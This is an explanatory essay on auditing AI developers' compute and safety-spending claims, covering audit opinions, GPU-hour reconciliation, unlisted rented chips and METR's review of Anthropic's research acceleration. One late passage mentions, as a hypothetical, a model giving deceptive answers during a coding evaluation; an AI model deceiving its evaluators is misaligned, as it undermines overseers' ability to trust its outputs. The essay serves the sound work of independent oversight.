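Take the developer that used 100 million GPU-hours, with 4 million labelled as safety work and 30 million unlabelled. A sample of the unlabelled hours put safety's share of all the hours between 4.9% and 6.1%. An auditor could accept a claim of 6%, but a claim of 8% would be at least 1.9 percentage points too high.

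Before the sample, the records showed only that the share was between 4% and 34%, so an auditor could not have accepted a claim of 12% or called it false. The auditor could have accepted a statement giving the full range, if the total was complete and the developer explained why the range was so wide. The standards allow wide ranges for estimates that are that uncertain. A developer with poor records can therefore still publish a statement that passes an audit, provided it claims no more precision than the records support.

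When a statement doesn't pass, the auditor's response depends on the kind of problem and how far it spreads.

| Problem | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statement contains a material error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence, and any error could be material | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a *qualified opinion*, the auditor accepts the statement except for a named part. If a developer has good records of its training runs but has lost those for one contractor's annotators, the auditor can accept everything except the annotators' hours. An *adverse opinion* means the statement as a whole is wrong, as it would be if a developer's main claim was that 20% of its compute went to safety and the logs showed 6%. A *disclaimer* means the auditor has no opinion, not that the developer lied. The claim of 12% would probably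 lead to a disclaimer if the statement reported only the safety share.

If a company blocks part of an audit, the rules also say that the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction, tell the board if the company refuses, and look for the same evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the gap could affect the whole statement, the auditor must resign or, where that isn't practical, disclaim an opinion.

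Managers must also sign a letter confirming that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. Signing gives executives a reason to be careful, but the letter is never sufficient evidence on its own. If it says that the developer has listed all its chips, the auditor still has to search for unlisted ones.

### Reconciling the parts with the total

*Reconciliation* means comparing the recorded parts with a control total and explaining the difference. The hypothetical developer with 10,000 H100s had 21.6 million GPU-hours available over 90 days, and its scheduler log covered 20 million. In this example, service tickets and the chips' counters account for most of the remaining 1.6 million.

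| Item | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Installed chips × hours in the period | 21.6 |
| Jobs in the scheduler log | −20.0 |
| Repairs and maintenance, from service tickets | −0.9 |
| Idle time, from the chips' counters | −0.3 |
| Unexplained | 0.4 |

Whether the remaining 400,000 GPU-hours are material depends on what the auditor is checking. At 40% utilisation they could have supplied about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the EU's threshold, which matters only if the developer was already close to the threshold. The large safety evaluation in the earlier example, however, would take only 11,000 GPU-hours, about 1/36 of the remainder. An auditor could therefore accept the developer's total and still be unable to rule out dozens of unrecorded evaluations of that size.

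Power readings probably wouldn't show whether the chips were working in those hours. If they were, they would have added at most about 2% to the electricity that the logged jobs used, and power per chip varies by more than that between kinds of jobs.

A reconciliation can also balance by accident. If the log counts 500,000 hours twice because restarted jobs appear under two job numbers, the double counting can offset another 500,000 hours that are missing. Comparing the figures week by week and cluster by cluster makes this less likely, because the two errors would have to fall in the same week and cluster.

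### Chips that are not on the list

Suppose the same developer also rented 5,000 H100s for those 90 days through a subsidiary and left them off its inventory. They would provide 10.8 million GPU-hours, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough to cross the EU's threshold without any of the declared chips. The unexplained difference in the reconciliation would still be 400,000 GPU-hours, because the rented hours are missing from both the control total and the log.

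An auditor has to start outside the developer's list of chips to find the rented ones. Financial auditors search for unrecorded debts by reading through payments made after the period ends and asking what each was for. At $2 an hour, the rented chips would cost $21.6 million, which should appear in somebody's bank records. The payments may be hard to find if a partner company paid the bill, or if the cloud company supplied the chips in exchange for shares.

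The auditor can also ask the developer's known suppliers to confirm what they provided, but this won't reach a supplier the auditor doesn't know about. A regulator that could ask every large cloud company and chip seller about its customers would be much more likely to find such a supplier, at least for chips in countries where it has the power to ask.

An auditor who has done this search should describe its result narrowly. The evidence can support a statement such as "We examined all payments above $1 million and found no other computing suppliers." Few auditors could justify, after the fact, the much stronger claim that the developer used no other chips.

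Miles Brundage, lead author on the 2020 proposal for high-precision compute measurement, has since proposed a scale for this kind of difference. He and more than 30 other experts published it in January 2026 as the AI Assurance Levels, part of a framework for auditing advanced AI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, while Level 4 is "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough for governments to base international agreements on.

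Limited and reasonable assurance describe how confident an auditor is in a particular statement. The AI Assurance Levels seem closer to a measure of how much deception an audit can withstand. The lowest level is for a cooperative company, and the highest is for a government with a motive to cheat. An auditor might therefore give reasonable assurance on all the compute in a developer's log without coming near Level 4, because the other parties to a treaty would also want to know about chips that nobody logged. Nor could an auditor use a Level 4 system that began operating today to find out what last spring's unlabelled jobs were for.

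### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went well beyond the access Level 1 describes. METR had to draw conclusions from the kinds of records a resource auditor would want, although the study wasn't a financial-style audit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly 1,100 working hours.

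thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it received. Besides figures for training compute and headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, it included:

- test scores for unreleased models
- the history of improvements in algorithms and in chip utilisation
- which staff had contributed to which advances
- lines of code and spending on AI agents over time

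The interviews had a scope, agreed in advance, that excluded the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Two of its researchers spent a good deal of time collecting and analysing data for METR, so nearly all the evidence came from the company under review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

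METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate drew on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

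That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the test tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The team's own range of 1.3 to 3 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the statistical interval.

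The assessment also shows that an outsider who checked every public score could still have underestimated the acceleration. The published documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

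A difference of less than 2% may also have been material. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR, working from the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but many readers would have taken it to mean something much lower. KSL reported that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

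### Redactions and a cancelled check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages. The key evidence that Anthropic removed included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

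METR could still form a view because its staff had seen the redacted evidence, but the redactions prevented everyone else from checking that view. Financial audits have a similar limitation, since investors never see the auditor's working papers. But investors have protections that METR's readers lack. Financial auditors follow published standards, regulators in many countries inspect their files, and investors may be able to sue them.

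METR has one advantage over a financial auditor because Anthropic didn't pay it. The company supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. But METR depends on developers for access, and it disclosed that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

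Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" and so increase the risks that concerned METR (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a good reason to keep research techniques secret, but a weaker one to withhold resource totals, such as how much the company's research compute had grown, because competitors couldn't learn from a total how to use their own chips.

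Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA reported that the six METR employees who have worked inside Anthropic since October can publish without the company's prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

The most important gap for a resource auditor is METR's unfinished check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. A financial auditor would have had to either press the company to restore the check or modify the audit opinion. METR disclosed the change and drew no conclusion about the split, which has much the same effect as a disclaimer of opinion on that one question. Anthropic's published figure of 6% for safety still has no public outside check, though the cancellation is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

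### Polls that reported a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's staff gave the most dramatic figures in the assessment. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double the staff's estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae reports two of METR's reasons: staff put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run them. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its wording and how it grouped the possible answers.

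The interviews were more useful because people described what had changed. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. An auditor could test the first account by counting experiments in the job log and the second by checking payroll.

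METR then estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the answer.

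### Tadepalli's objection

METR ruled out training compute, but a developer also uses a lot of compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more chips. Part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI would then be due to additional research compute.

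Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company multiplies its research compute by K, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. Labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%.

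Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (0.80 × 0.55) and 36% to research compute (0.80 × 0.45), which together make up METR's 80%. The other 20% remains unexplained.

These percentages are shares of the logarithm of the speed-up, because the causes multiply rather than add. If progress doubled in speed, AI's effect on labour multiplied its speed by about 1.36, additional compute by 1.28 and everything else by 1.15.

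The weak assumption is that Anthropic increased its research compute by as much as AI increased its labour. That would be the best choice only if each additional GPU-hour cost the same as the last. If extra compute became more expensive, the company would buy less of it, and AI's share would be higher. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to several cases, holding METR's 80% fixed as the combined effect of AI and the additional compute.

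| Rise in the cost of an additional GPU-hour when research compute doubles | Increase in compute when labour doubles | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 57% |
| 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 64% |
| So steep that the company adds no compute | None | 80% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI would reach 80% if the cost rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. The table gives 64% for that case because it attributes a fifth of the acceleration to other causes. To reach 80%, compute would have to account for that fifth too.

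Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts and the rise in rental prices early in the year are some evidence that additional compute did cost more. In a passage Barlark quotes, one researcher told METR that the team was now limited only by "ideas & compute". Tadepalli takes such remarks as a sign of how important research compute is, and they also suggest that staff wanted more of it than they could get. If the formula is about right, a share somewhat above 44% therefore seems more likely than 44%.

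The exponents are uncertain too. With 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI's share would be at least 72%. Tadepalli considers such an extreme split implausible because a company would normally spend more on whichever input contributes more, and AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute.

The same formula gives a rough test of the staff polls. If AI had made research labour 12 times as productive and compute had not increased, progress would have been 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Even METR's 80% would have required AI to make labour about 2.7 times as productive if compute had not increased. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered a fourfold gain from an earlier model very unlikely. Greenblatt used a much stricter standard than the polls did, defining a fourfold gain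 as one that Anthropic would value as much as having every employee work four hours in each hour, without AI.

Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by disclosing its monthly research compute since 2024, in H100-equivalents. Those figures would show whether growth had accelerated along with AI use. The company's published spending can't show this because it also covers serving customers.

Even perfect records would not settle the rest of the dispute. Suppose the logs showed that research compute had grown exactly as Tadepalli assumes, and that Anthropic bought the additional chips only because AI had given its researchers so many more ideas to test. One can credit those chips to AI, which caused the purchase, or count them separately. In the example where progress doubled, removing both AI and the additional chips leaves progress 1.15 times as fast as before, while removing only AI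 leaves it 1.47 times as fast. The 80% figure credits the chips to AI, and the 44% figure counts them separately. Choosing between them is a matter of convention, as is dividing a base model between two releases.

### Can later evidence replace a missing label?

Missing labels raise a broader doubt about every method of reconstruction. Machine records show what ran, where and for how long, but not why. If nobody wrote down the reason, an auditor has to ask the people involved, who usually work for the developer, have an interest in the answer and may have forgotten the details. Later evidence can rule out some explanations, but on this view it can't establish a job's purpose if nobody recorded it at the time.

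A list of start times and chip counts doesn't show why a job was run, but other traces can. If a job loaded a file of requests for help with weapons, ran a release candidate on them and saved a table of refusals, an auditor can easily infer its purpose. The code and data show what the job did, and many accounting rules, including most of the European Commission's, depend only on that.

A statement is also better evidence when the speaker had little reason to mislead the auditor. An engineer who told a colleague in March that "the bio test crashed again" was not trying to influence an audit in November, so that message is better evidence than the same engineer's answer to the auditor. Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger for the same reason, since a developer near the legal threshold has little reason to falsely admit that an unlabelled job trained its model.

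Several weak traces can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose 5% of unlabelled jobs are safety work, and each trace appears in 90% of safety jobs and 10% of other jobs. A job with one trace has a 32% chance of being safety work. With two independent traces the chance is 81%, and with three it is 97%.

If the three traces come from a single source, however, the chance stays at 32%. A job's name, its entry in the experiment tracker and its line in a quarterly report count as only one piece of evidence if software copied the name into the tracker and a manager copied it into the report. An auditor should therefore ask who made each record, when, and from what. Dataset access logs, messages between colleagues and a published evaluation report would together be much better evidence, because different people or systems usually produce them.

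An auditor who wants to estimate a total needs to explain only a random sample of a few hundred jobs. If the list of jobs is complete and the auditor can explain nearly all of the sampled jobs, the missing labels on the others don't matter much.

Sampling works much less well for one particular evaluation. If an evaluation took 11,000 of the 30 million unlabelled GPU-hours, a sample of 400 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of it. The sample would give a good estimate for all safety work but almost no information about that evaluation, so the auditor would have to search for its traces directly. If the search fails, the auditor can report only that no record turned up, since one may still exist in an old message or on a former employee's laptop.

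Sometimes nobody recorded the link between usage and its purpose. For example, a team may start a job to measure a model's coding ability, notice deceptive answers and keep it running as a safety study. If nobody noted when the purpose changed, the auditor can give the job's total hours and perhaps the date when the team first discussed deception, but cannot use later evidence to divide the hours exactly between the two purposes. Complete records would not have settled METR's 80% figure either, because it depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody could have recorded.
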